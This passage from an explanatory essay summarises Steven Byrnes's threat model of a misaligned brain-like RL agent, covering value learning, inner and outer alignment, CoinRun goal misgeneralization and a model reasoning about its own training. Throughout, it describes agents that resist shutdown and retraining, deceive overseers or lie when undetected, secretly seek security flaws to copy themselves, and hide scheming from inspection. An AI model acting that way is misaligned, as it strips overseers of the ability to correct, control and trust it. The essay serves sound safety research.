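# Steven Byrnes's threat model of a misaligned, brain-like reinforcement learning agent

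## The kind of AGI the 2021 post assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine that can learn to do the whole range of mental work people do, including work nobody prepared it for. On 25 March 2021, Steven Byrnes published *My AGI Threat Model: Misaligned Model-Based RL Agent* on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI do what people intend. Unlike many arguments that AGI would be dangerous, the essay describes a particular design for an AGI and argues that this design would lead to catastrophe.

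Byrnes is a physicist by training who now works on AGI safety as a research fellow at Astera, a nonprofit research institute. He wrote the post in response to a call from Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, for more discussion of "threat models", meaning stories about how people build AGI, what that AGI looks like, and what goes wrong. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, wanted a picture of the risk "grounded in reality". Richard Ngo had recently tried to supply one in *AGI Safety From First Principles*, which Byrnes admired but found less specific than he had in mind.

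### Reward, value and planning

The design uses reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by reward. For example, suppose a woman has just moved to a new town and wants good coffee. Her reward function is whatever in her brain turns a good sip into pleasure, and it is mostly inactive while she is still walking around. Her world model is the learned part that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. It includes her growing knowledge of the town, such as which lane leads to the river and which café shuts at four. Her value function is a learned sense of how promising a situation or an idea is. After a few weeks, the corner of Mill Street cheers her up, even though she has never been served anything there. The planner comes up with proposals, such as turning left at the bridge, and keeps those the value function rates highly.

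People often confuse reward with value, which is an estimate of the reward still to come. A commenter on the post illustrated the difference with an agent that gets reward for being high up. Near the top of a slide, the agent's reward is high, but the value of being there is very low because the agent will soon be at the bottom.

How does a street corner acquire value? The textbook answer is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which nudges the estimate for each situation towards what the next situation suggests:

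V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present situation and s′ is the next one. V(s) and V(s′) are the current estimates of their values, and r is the reward the agent receives in moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate changes. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V(s). The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect.

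Suppose the corner has a value of 2 and the café doorway a value of 8, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5. Crossing the street brings no reward, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2, and the corner's value rises by half of that, to 4.6. After enough walks, value spreads back from the cup to the doorway, the corner and eventually her own front door. Byrnes assumes that an AGI would use some generalization of this rule, but he doesn't specify which.

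### Four boxes

The agent diagrammed in *My AGI Threat Model* learns a world model, a value function and a planner. A fourth part, which Byrnes calls the "reward function calculator", contains whatever the programmers put there. This is model-based RL, because the agent learns to predict the world and plans with its predictions. The planner proposes something, the world model predicts what would follow, and the value function scores it. The agent then corrects the value function using the rewards it actually receives. By default, Byrnes imagines the three learned parts starting from random numbers and running through one extremely long episode until they have picked up common sense. He thinks using many shorter episodes instead would make no real difference.

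The value function takes as input the world model's latent variables, the internal quantities the model uses to represent things, rather than the camera pixels directly. Values can therefore attach to any concept the agent has learned, including concepts about how to think. Byrnes's example is the thought "differentiate both sides of the equation", which can itself seem promising to someone stuck on a calculus problem. An agent of this kind can choose to think it much as it might choose to move an arm.

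One commenter, who wrote the "learning normativity" research agenda, doubted that machine-learning engineers would build a system that gives each abstract concept its own value, because in a neural network it is more natural to compute one value from the whole internal state. Byrnes granted this and offered a more modest version, which is all the design needs. In this version, "she is differentiating both sides" could get a different value from "she is writing down a bunch of funny symbols", even when the camera input is identical.

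He also admitted to being vague about whether the value function scores situations, actions or entire plans. He thinks brains can favor an action either for its foreseen result or for itself. The newcomer may put on her coat because she pictures the coffee ten minutes away, or because months of good mornings have made putting on the coat feel good by itself. Byrnes mostly has the first case in mind, since he thinks most of the danger comes from foresighted plans. He can also skip an old debate about whether advanced AI would have goals, because this AGI has them by construction. Its goals are whatever its value function currently rates highly.

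The existing system Byrnes points to is MuZero, which Google's DeepMind described in 2019 and published in *Nature* in 2020. MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and a set of Atari video games without anyone giving it the rules. One part of its network compresses the board or screen into a hidden state. Another predicts the next hidden state and the reward for any candidate move, and a third turns a hidden state into a value and a list of promising moves. A tree search then tries out possible futures inside the learned model. MuZero therefore closely resembles the agent Byrnes describes, including a value function that takes the model's internal variables as input. But DeepMind trained MuZero afresh for each game, its reward was just the score or the result, and it chose from a fixed set of moves. Its weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) stopped changing when training stopped, and it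 has no equivalent of having a new idea and then deciding whether the idea is any good.

### Why expect this design

Byrnes's first reason is that the design extends research already under way. His second, which matters more to him, is that he thinks human intelligence works more or less like this. If he is right, the design has at least one working example, and no rival route to AGI has any. Neuroscience would also be a second route to the design, because people who study the brain's learning algorithms would be working towards it whether or not they mean to. The second reason depends heavily on his view of the brain, and someone who rejects that view is left with only the design's resemblance to MuZero.

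Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to source code. Engineers write the learning algorithm, training corresponds to a lifetime, and the trained system corresponds to an adult. Shortly before the post, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he had argued against the alternative, in which engineers run an enormous automated search until it finds an intelligent algorithm, as evolution found the brain. In that scenario, the search designs the algorithm, the programmers cannot tell how it learns, and it then runs as an AGI on its own.

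His best argument is that automated search works well for programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms suit it less well, because a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the principles behind them are few and general. A critic in the comments called the post "strawmanish" and cited a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an automated search rediscovered TD learning. Byrnes replied that by his count the search had supplied at most 104 bits of information, which would go into what would probably be thousands of lines of human-written code, and that its designers had purposely made it able to express existing algorithms. His reply answers that example, but is less effective against the objection, made in another comment, that machine learning, unlike aircraft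 design, already gets most of its results from massive automated search. Byrnes conceded that his historical comparisons "only go so far".

Byrnes treats the bottom box as an open research question about which reward function would let such a system grow very powerful and still stay under human control. In the threat-model post, he thinks that orders of magnitude more people work on the three learning boxes than on this question. So he expects that when the learning parts approach AGI, most researchers will still be using rewards like "get correct answers on these math problems". He makes an exception for additions that help the system learn, such as a reward for curiosity.

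Byrnes is sure that simple rewards would produce agents with goals no human would want. Such agents would be unsuitable for robots or consumer products, but they would be good enough for publishing papers, winning funding and further improving the learning algorithms, so the problem need not slow research. He expects people to work on the reward later, by trial and error. Some will reward the system when a human approves of its text, and somebody will probably reward it when a bank balance goes up. This is a forecast about what researchers will find worth their time, and it would be wrong if a breakthrough in designing safe rewards came first.

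### Whether the system must keep learning

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack it. A language model usually starts a second conversation with no memory of what someone explained to it in the first. In Byrnes's AGI, however, all three learned parts keep changing after deployment. He calls this online learning, and it drew more resistance than any other assumption in the design.

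In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes explains why he thinks an AGI must keep updating its world model and value function. It should be able to learn a new idea in conversation and refer back to it indefinitely, which requires changes to the world model. It then has to learn when the idea is useful, which requires changes to the value function. It also has to break problems down. If a better microscope is valuable, and the planner finds that a smaller laser would make one possible, then something must mark "invent a smaller laser" as valuable in its own right.

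The learning-normativity commenter found this "pretty implausible" as a forecast. The field was moving in the other direction. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had persuaded people that massive advance training on varied enough data teaches a system how to learn. Such a model can use an idea from a conversation while its weights stay frozen, and a separate memory could store the idea for later. The commenter found the points about the value function more interesting, but expected new architectures to handle those too. The laser example looks weaker than Byrnes suggests, because a planner that scores whole plans can take into account that the laser leads to the microscope without permanently changing the value function.

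Byrnes makes his stronger case in *Against evolution*. He claims that if an AGI works on a hard question from time 0 to time 10, what it learns in the first half has to be available, as real understanding, in the second. Humans use the same process to work things out whether they are solving a problem or studying. A model with frozen weights would need two processes, one that builds knowledge into the weights during training and another that builds it out of temporary activity afterwards, so engineers would have to solve the central problem of AGI twice. Shah replied that a system could write to an external memory instead of editing its weights, and that developers could alternate training with periods of use lasting days or more. He would not be surprised if constant weight changes were the most efficient method, but he would be surprised if they were more efficient by many orders of magnitude.

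Byrnes returned to the question in March 2026 in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Imitative learning trains a system to produce what someone else would produce, as when a language model learns to predict human text. In his example, a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, watches an RL agent learn the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, and its weights are then frozen. Over another ten million moves, the agent would keep improving until it played better than anything the transformer had seen. Byrnes says the frozen transformer would not, because it would have to simulate millions of changes to another network's weights using only its temporary activations. He calls this a narrow point and warns readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence, which is a separate dispute.

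A commenter named Alex objected that the model can leave itself notes. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond them. He argued that the model rereads the text from scratch for each word it produces, with only as many steps of reasoning as the network has layers, whereas a learner has to understand matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. Alex pointed out that written notes carry conclusions from the last layer back to the first, and that RL could train a model to write explanations suited to itself. Byrnes considered such notes just a longer textbook. Alex became a little less confident, but still thought notes that work might exist for some near-future model, and added that automating AI research may not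 require learning this deep.

Byrnes has the better explanation of why notes are a poor substitute for understanding. His claim that no possible text would be good enough is much stronger, and nobody had tested it when he made it. He also cited models' difficulty with unusual private codebases, but that was an impression of early 2026 models, and models change quickly.

Other replies objected to the word "imitation". One argued that the limit comes from the transformer, whose fixed depth caps how many learning steps it can simulate, and that a network with a persistent internal state might avoid it. Another commenter had built a small network of that kind, which imitated a strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps and then kept learning successfully to step 100. That is a counterexample to the slogan, though the task requires keeping running tallies but no new concepts. A third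 commenter cited a paper in which the imitator seemed to outperform its teacher, then conceded having misread the graph. Byrnes proposed a good test, which is to cut off the training data while the teacher is still improving and see whether the student keeps improving.

Other proposals do change the weights. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, uses a second network to write a document's contents into a small add-on to a language model's weights. Byrnes did not count this as real continual learning, which he thinks requires a system that can keep building new concepts on old ones. He left open whether some other loop of gathering data and retraining might do this.

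Such a loop might be enough for the threat model. One reader of the 2021 post expected frequent updates and redeployments to have the same effect as online learning in the medium term. The agent's values would still shift after release, but in jumps, and its developers would have a chance to test each new version before releasing it.

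## How the agent's goals come apart from what its designers want

Programmers write the agent's reward function but not its value function, so the agent's goals can differ from what its designers want in two ways. The reward function may not match what the designers want, which Byrnes calls the outer alignment problem. The value function may not match the rewards the agent would actually collect over time, which he calls the inner alignment problem. For example, a manager who wants happy customers but pays a bonus for short phone calls has an outer alignment problem. If a clerk comes to believe, wrongly, that the bonus depends on wearing a tie, the manager also has an inner alignment problem.

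Before Byrnes used the term "inner alignment", Evan Hubinger and co-authors had used it in 2019 for a different worry, that training might produce an optimizer nobody planned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes how a model may learn a process of optimization without being explicitly trained to do so, and how that process may have a different objective from the one the designers specified. Engineers build the planner into Byrnes's agent on purpose, so he doesn't have to show that a search process will emerge inside a network. He only has to show that a learned function will be wrong about something important, which makes his version easier to argue for.

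### Different inputs and the Bellman equation

In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes first argues that value and reward must differ because they take different inputs. The reward function takes whatever the programmers connect to it, such as a button, a page of math answers or a camera feed. The value function takes concepts from the world model. A woman can therefore like football, and she can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, which no pain or sweetness detector could evaluate. She can't like a pattern of sights and sounds she has never conceived of, even if it would delight her, so she will never plan to bring it about. Byrnes allows one exception, a reward function that is itself an AGI inspecting the first AGI's thoughts, but he thinks this idea is too undeveloped to count on.

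This proves less than it seems to. A rain gauge measures water and a forecaster studies pressure maps, and the forecast can still be right. The learning-normativity commenter made the objection precise: nobody in RL wants the value function to equal the reward function. A correct value function is one that solves the Bellman equation for a given reward function and world model:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

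Here a is an action, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads from situation s to situation s′. The sum averages over possible next situations, and the maximum picks the best action. The reward r and the discount factor γ have the same meaning as in the TD learning update formula.

The commenter's playground slide shows how much reward and correct value can differ. Suppose the reward for each step is the height in meters of the place the agent moves to, and γ is 0.9. At the top of a slide, 3 meters up, the agent is about to pass the 1-meter mark and then sit on the ground for good, so the value of being there is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. On a platform 2 meters high, where the agent can stay forever, V = 2 + 0.9V, so the value is 20. The platform is lower than the top of the slide, but its correct value is twenty times as large.

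Byrnes replied "you're right, I was wrong" and changed the post, which now compares the value function with the "(sum of the) reward function". He still calls the two "necessarily misaligned", but the argument from inputs now supports only the narrower claim that an agent often has to judge ideas no reward has ever affected, and that its values for those ideas are extrapolations. The commenter later suggested a better test of inner alignment, which is that the value function's predictions should never be catastrophically bad, however good they are on average. Whether an agent would fail that test depends on how its learning goes wrong, and Byrnes lists five ways this can happen.

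### Five ways for the value function to go wrong

Past rewards never fully determine what an agent will value next, because many value functions fit the same history but differ in new situations. Valuing the reward signal itself always fits, and it leads to wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward instead of doing the task. Byrnes also gives the example of two value functions, one that penalizes lying and one that penalizes getting caught lying.

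An example with invented numbers illustrates the lying case. Suppose every episode lasts one step, and the overseers catch every lie and score it −1. The value function has one weight for "lied" and one for "was caught", both starting at zero. Since the two always occur together, each lie pushes both weights down equally, until they settle at −0.5 each. These weights predict the score perfectly, but so would (−1, 0), an aversion to lying, or (0, −1), an aversion only to getting caught. Now suppose the agent meets a task worth +0.7 that it can finish only by telling a lie nobody will detect, and that declining the task is worth 0.

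| Weight on "lied" | Weight on "was caught" | Value of the task with the lie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 | Lies |
| −1 | 0 | −0.3 | Declines |
| 0 | −1 | +0.7 | Lies |

More training makes this worse. If undetected lies score 0, an agent with enough experience of both outcomes ends up at (0, −1). Its value function then predicts the rewards exactly, which removes the inner problem, but the agent lies whenever it can get away with it. An agent that started at (−1, 0) would avoid lying at first, because it turns down the +0.7 task and never discovers that the lie would have carried no penalty. But it would lie for a task worth +1.5, and its aversion to lying would then start to weaken.

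The learning algorithm can also credit a reward to the wrong cause. When an unexpected reward arrives, the algorithm guesses what produced it and raises the value of that supposed cause. For example, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but she was coming down with the flu. Byrnes counts superstitions as the same kind of mistake. He adds that the agent isn't trying to avoid these mistakes, at least early on, because assigning credit is how it gets its motives in the first place.

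An agent's desires can also conflict. Byrnes likes candy, but he also likes the idea of not eating it. When he isn't hungry, his wish to be healthy is stronger, and he can use the moment to throw out all his candy and make it harder to buy more. Similarly, an AGI with several motives might act on one of them to suppress the others permanently, and designers who were counting on a balance might not be able to predict which would win. They could try to reward a single coherent thing instead, but Byrnes doubts this is straightforward, because what looks like one motive to a human may correspond to several concepts in the agent's world model, and those can conflict too.

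A goal can also change its meaning as the agent learns more, which researchers call an ontological crisis. Suppose the goal is "do what I want you to do", and the AGI begins with a crude psychology in which its programmer is a single rational agent. Later it learns that the programmer has a brain made of neurons and contradictory wishes that vary with the situation. The goal is the same, but it is no longer clear what it refers to. Byrnes imagines an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and converts to panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind. It stops valuing human lives above those of ants. Testing before release would be unlikely to reveal this problem, because the AGI would not yet have encountered the idea that causes it.

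Finally, the agent may manipulate its own training. People do this when they put their phones across the room to get work done, and a few wear wristbands to give themselves electric shocks. In the comments, Byrnes compared reward to an outside entity that "swoops in from time to time and edits the utility function", the agent's scale of what is good. The agent doesn't automatically want reward, just as not every human is a hedonist, and it may want to stop the editing. A corrigible agent, one willing to let its overseers correct, retrain or shut it down, would be an exception. But Byrnes says nobody knows how to build one, and even that agent would go through an early period before it developed this motive.

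This last failure depends on the others, since the agent must already have a wrong goal to protect and must understand its own training well enough to interfere with it. Most of Byrnes's examples come from human life, which is reasonable for a brain-like design, though people also recover from many of these errors, as Barrett did when she found out she had the flu.

### Getting the reward function right

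The lying agent at (0, −1) has learned to do exactly what its reward function rewards, so the remaining fault is in the reward function itself, which makes it an outer misalignment. A reward function must ultimately be machine code, and there is no simple way to write a common-sense idea such as honesty in that form. Programmers write an approximation, and an agent that optimizes hard for it will find the cases where the approximation is wrong. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. Designers could keep correcting the reward with human feedback, but human judgment is expensive, and people can't always tell whether the agent did the right thing, let alone whether it did so for the right reason.

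The other outer problem comes from rewards that designers add to make the agent more capable. The main example is curiosity. An AGI may need a curiosity reward to explore and figure things out, but the reward also shapes its values, giving it something to want that the designers don't want for its own sake. Byrnes speculates that such an AGI might come to love inventing and solving ever harder math problems, and use up every resource within reach to keep doing so.

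Byrnes isn't strongly committed to the division between inner and outer alignment. He suspects that any good solution would have to connect the designers' intentions directly to the value function.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on the inner problem uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. In these levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the only reward was 10 for reaching it. In the test levels the researchers put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

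The agent's training method has two learned parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic, or value function, that estimates value. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The reward function was correct, but the critic had learned to value the end of the level rather than the coin, which is an example of Byrnes's ambiguity failure in a real network.

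Then the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and passed through it in all 114 cases. So the actor was pursuing neither the coin nor the positions the critic valued most. This suggests a third gap that Byrnes leaves out, between an agent's value function and its behavior. The gap may be smaller in his design, because the planner checks its proposals against the value function before acting, while the CoinRun actor uses the critic only during training.

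In another of their games, the agent kept pursuing a means to reward beyond the point where it was useful. The agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. It was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the tests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

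Goal generalization in CoinRun improved greatly when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. A little variety in training helps a lot when designers know which two things they need to separate and can do it by moving a coin. But to train an agent to avoid lying, rather than just getting caught, they would have to penalize lies that they had failed to detect.

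The failure can also be hard to see in an agent's scores. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it, and the standard agent's small advantage may come from better dodging of monsters and lava. An agent using a different method did better. It kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward, and it turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

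The standard agents had stopped learning by the time of the test. An agent of Byrnes's kind would reach the end of the level, receive no reward, and lower its estimate of the value of getting there. Continual learning should therefore correct this particular mistake if the reward function is right and the agent survives long enough to learn.

### Too little updating, or too much

But an agent also learns the flaws in its reward function through the same repair process. Byrnes's later post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) centers on this dilemma. He distinguishes learning about the world from updating desires, which he calls "sculpting". Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala updates her world model but not her desires, whereas someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it gains a new desire.

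Too much sculpting makes the agent's desires match the reward function so closely that the agent exploits errors in that function, which is known as specification gaming. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the agent might force people to approve by kidnapping their families. With too little sculpting, the agent keeps whatever half-formed goals it had when the updates stopped, as the CoinRun agents did. In the invented lying example, the weights (−0.5, −0.5) are under-sculpted and the weights (0, −1) are fully sculpted, but an agent with either set lies.

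Byrnes is skeptical that designers could freeze an AGI's desires at the right moment, the way engineers often stop training early to prevent a model from memorizing noise. This would work if the intended goal were simpler than its rivals, so that the agent learned it first, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth sketched a hopeful picture along these lines in 2020. But Byrnes doesn't think "don't be misleading" is simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He is "pretty sure" that the bad version comes first, because it is directly connected to people getting annoyed, which the agent can observe. If so, the goal is wrong from the first update and there is no right moment to stop. The argument is plausible, but he gives no experiment to support it.

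Even a well-chosen desire may not last once the updates stop. Suppose designers make "human flourishing" desirable to an AGI, which then considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. The action fits some of what people mean by flourishing and conflicts with the rest. A human would think it over and consult her own feelings, but an AGI without human social instincts has only a set of associations, and Byrnes can't say how it would resolve the conflict. He thinks people underestimate this danger because to them "flourishing" is nearly a synonym for "good". When they test the concept on a strange case, they use their entire moral sense, so the concept seems to work.

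A commenter answered that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they picked up in training. The commenter also thought human morality owes more to culture than Byrnes allows, since for most of history people lived alongside slaves without objecting. Byrnes had anticipated the point about language models. He thinks the cases they handle aren't really new, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He may be right, but this makes his claim hard to test, because almost any scenario a tester could invent has some precedent in print. He expects failures of this kind to be blatant, but admits this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

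### Models that reason about their own training

An AGI could also limit how much learning changes its desires. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AGI might likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires, or break into its own code and turn down the learning rate. This is good if its desires are already good, and bad otherwise. He expects AGIs to resist changes to their desires by default, because of instrumental convergence, but he doesn't think this is inevitable, since people often welcome the ways their desires change as they get older.

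The recent evidence on whether a trained system will think about its own training without prompting comes from language models, which lack the separate value function and planner of Byrnes's design. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes behavior noticed in transcripts of routine tests at the safety lab Apollo Research. The model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs and that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers hadn't tried to elicit the behavior.

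GLM-5.3 appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and then pursue those goals after release. Their best guess is that the habit came from reward-seeking and "metagaming", which is reasoning about the test or the scoring instead of the task. OpenAI has described how a metagaming model may correctly recognize a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

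## From wrong goals to catastrophe

Byrnes uses six assumptions to argue that wrong goals lead to catastrophe. In *My AGI Threat Model* he gives a reason for each but no probabilities, though he calls each of the first five either the default or very likely.

1. The AGI's value function at least sometimes ends up misaligned and non-corrigible, so the agent tries to avoid shutdown, copy itself and gain power. Byrnes expects this because learning can go wrong in so many ways. He adds that programmers could have a misbehaving AGI in front of them, reproduce the failure at will, and still not know how to fix it.
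2. More and more groups can train such an AGI, and it is hard to monitor or stop them. AI researchers tend to publish their ideas, better tools and teaching make those ideas easier to use, and there are already several billion graphics processors around the world. Thousands of skilled researchers work without oversight, and there may be secret military labs too.
3. There is no widely accepted proof that a safe value function is impossible. "Wanting to help the human" looks like something a value function could contain, and people will never run out of plausible ideas for putting it there.
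4. There is no easy, low-risk way to check whether such an idea works. The agent's final values depend on the reward, the environment and random details of how it happens to conceptualize things, so people may have to build it to find out.
5. A safer design doesn't exist, or needs many years of work. Nobody can build an AGI of any kind yet, so Byrnes expects there to be one way before there are several.
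6. Once misaligned AGIs are improving and copying themselves around the internet, things may go very badly even if some people also build aligned ones. Rogue systems can steal, spread lies, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They may also have a head start, and they may be able to keep their existence secret.

The reason for the fifth assumption is weak. The first way people find to build AGI could turn out to be the safer one.

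Byrnes is pessimistic about safe test environments because the agent keeps learning after it leaves them. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he compares such an environment to a childhood home. Parents can shape a child's behavior at home, but once the child grows up and moves to a distant city, they settle into whatever habits work there.

The number of groups that could build an AGI matters more because nobody can prove that safe values are impossible or easily test whether a method works. Either a proof or an easy test would show overconfident groups their mistake. Without them, the group most confident in its plan goes ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has a 5% chance of wrongly convincing itself that its method is safe. If their judgments are independent, the chance that twenty groups will all hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With fifty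 groups, it is about 8%.

Byrnes sets his scenario in a slow takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it over years rather than days or weeks. He expects a series of worsening accidents that ends in an irreversible catastrophe. One group's accident doesn't prove that another group's method will fail, so even alarming accidents might not lead the groups to agree to stop. He thinks a fast takeoff would be worse.

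### Why a wrong goal leads to power-seeking

The argument depends on the agent seeking power, which many wrong goals would not require. Byrnes relies here on instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different long-term goals to require the same means. In *The technical alignment problem* (last revised in January 2026), a chapter of his series on brain-like AGI, he works through the example of an AGI that wants to cure cancer.

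Suppose the agent wants a cure for a disease to be found, and its programmer opens her laptop to change its goals. The planner proposes letting her. The world model predicts that this would make a cure less likely, so the value function gives the thought a low score and the agent drops it. The planner then proposes tricking her. A cure still looks likely, so the agent keeps this thought and builds on it. The agent doesn't need to value its own survival for this to happen. Byrnes compares the agent to an old, sick writer who refuses to die before finishing a novel.

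In 2021 Byrnes argued that most possible value functions would lead to this. He reasoned that a random dictionary word, taken as a goal, would usually name a pattern that an agent could expand, or make more certain, without limit. An agent that valued teapots, for example, could always make more of them or guard them better. The argument works less well for words like "politely" and "enough". Training also favors goals that went along with reward, rather than picking them at random, and some of those goals are local and soon achieved. The CoinRun agent, for example, came to value the end of the level, and a larger computer would not help it once it got there.

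Byrnes's climate example is more convincing, because it starts from a goal that a programmer might try to instill. She wants an AGI to do what she wants, and she happens to want climate change solved. If training goes perfectly, the AGI works on the climate only as a means of doing what she wants. If training goes slightly wrong, it may want climate change solved as an end in itself, which would give it a reason to resist her if she changes her mind. Byrnes thinks this error could easily happen because the human brain doesn't seem to have a built-in distinction between means and ends.

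Byrnes doesn't accept the argument, made by some researchers, that an AGI only has to be roughly corrigible because it would then help its overseers correct its remaining flaws. He thinks that even if this were true, training is so error-prone that it could fail to make the AGI roughly corrigible at all.

Rohin Shah put a useful condition on the argument in *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), a survey by researchers at DeepMind. Planning becomes dangerous when the agent's measure of success is both misaligned and "resource-unbounded", meaning that an agent with significantly more resources can do significantly better on it. His example is an agent that counts paperclips:

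- If it prints gibberish forever, it adds about zero paperclips.
- If it orders paperclips with its designer's money, it adds about a million before someone notices and turns it off.
- If it obeys everyone while secretly looking for security flaws, then copies itself and makes sure nobody can switch it off, it adds an astronomical number.

According to the survey, a weakness in this argument is that the last plan is much more complex than the others, so the agent is less likely to think of it. However, many dangerous plans can be described briefly.

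Under Shah's condition, the question depends on what jobs people will give an AGI rather than on how a word is defined. Curing diseases and making money are both open-ended, and more resources help with either.

By 2026 Byrnes had a narrower position. Instrumental convergence, he now writes, comes from preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks, months or longer ahead, because investments then have time to pay off. He calls these "consequentialist" preferences. The discount factor γ from the TD learning formula can illustrate the effect of time. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step, or spend ten steps gathering resources for no reward and then earn 2 at every step. The two plans are worth:

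Work now: 1/(1 − γ)

Gather resources first: 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, working now is worth 10 and gathering resources first is worth about 7. With γ at 0.99, working now is worth 100 and gathering resources first is worth about 181. The agent has the same job in both cases, but it gathers resources first only when it gives enough weight to later rewards.

Byrnes thinks designers might try to build an AGI without preferences about the distant future and fail. If they succeeded, their AGI would accomplish little, and a less careful company would overtake them with one that had such preferences. But he rejects the view that a powerful AGI must have only preferences of this kind. Humans have a mix. For example, a woman may want her company to grow and also simply not want to be a liar. Societies of such people developed science and the global economy, so he thinks a brain-like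 AGI could have a mix too, if someone works out how to give it one.

### Ruthless by default

A month later, Byrnes was much blunter in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. An AI choosing actions at random would never found a successful company or invent a new science, so something must explain how an AI that does these things finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice: either the AI imitates people, or it searches for actions that bring about the future it wants. He doesn't think imitation can reach superintelligence.

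Searching for the best plan tends to make an agent ruthless even when its goal is innocent. If the agent thinks it's good for the human to be happy, it looks for the plan most likely to make him happy, which may be to drug him.

Humans are the obvious counterexample, since they plan well enough to build civilizations and most of them aren't sociopaths. Byrnes answers that evolution gave them social instincts, and that programmers don't yet know how to write a reward function that does the same. He thinks a solution "probably exists", but he can't rule out that making a kind mind takes a human body and a childhood among humans at human speed. So when he says "by default", he is predicting what people will build if nobody solves this problem first.

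Another commenter thought that developers could select AIs for kindness, as social life did with humans. Someone who only pretended to care about his friends would probably slip up and lose them. Developers have better ways to catch an AI that is pretending, since they can watch everything it does, test it in altered situations and examine its internal workings. They could also use AIs that are just as capable to judge it.

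Byrnes replied that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works for a kind one. He also doesn't think keeping up a pretense takes much thought, since people switch easily between talking about a TV character and talking about the actor. If developers looked inside a model and found it scheming, they could retrain it the same way and get the same result, or train against what they found and teach it to hide its thoughts.

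However, copying only lets the ruthless agent do equally well. To do better, it needs situations where dishonesty benefits it and nobody notices, so the outcome depends heavily on how much the overseers miss.

Another objection was that Byrnes's planner maximizes its own evaluation of learned concepts, which could include loyalty or keeping promises. The same commenter cautioned that a long search may find plans that score well on "obedience" without being obedient, because they exploit errors in the agent's model. But an agent whose plans exploit its own errors won't get much done in the real world, so developers may have to solve this problem anyway to make a capable AGI. This seems the most promising objection, and it fits Byrnes's view in January that preferences can be mixed.

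Another proposal was to keep repeating character training, which teaches a language model to behave like an honest and kind persona, for as long as the AI keeps learning. In the later replies to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argued that this works only while the model stays close to human writing, in which people who promise to be honest usually are. If everyone who wrote "I'm gonna be honest" then told a lie, the same training would produce a model that lies. The training becomes less reliable as the weights drift away from that writing. Using a fixed AI judge would avoid the drift, but he expects a strong learner to find ways to fool it.

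### Why switching it off works, until it doesn't

One reader expected companies to learn alignment through practice. The reader argued that customers won't buy unsafe products and that there will be years of mistakes and repairs before superintelligence.

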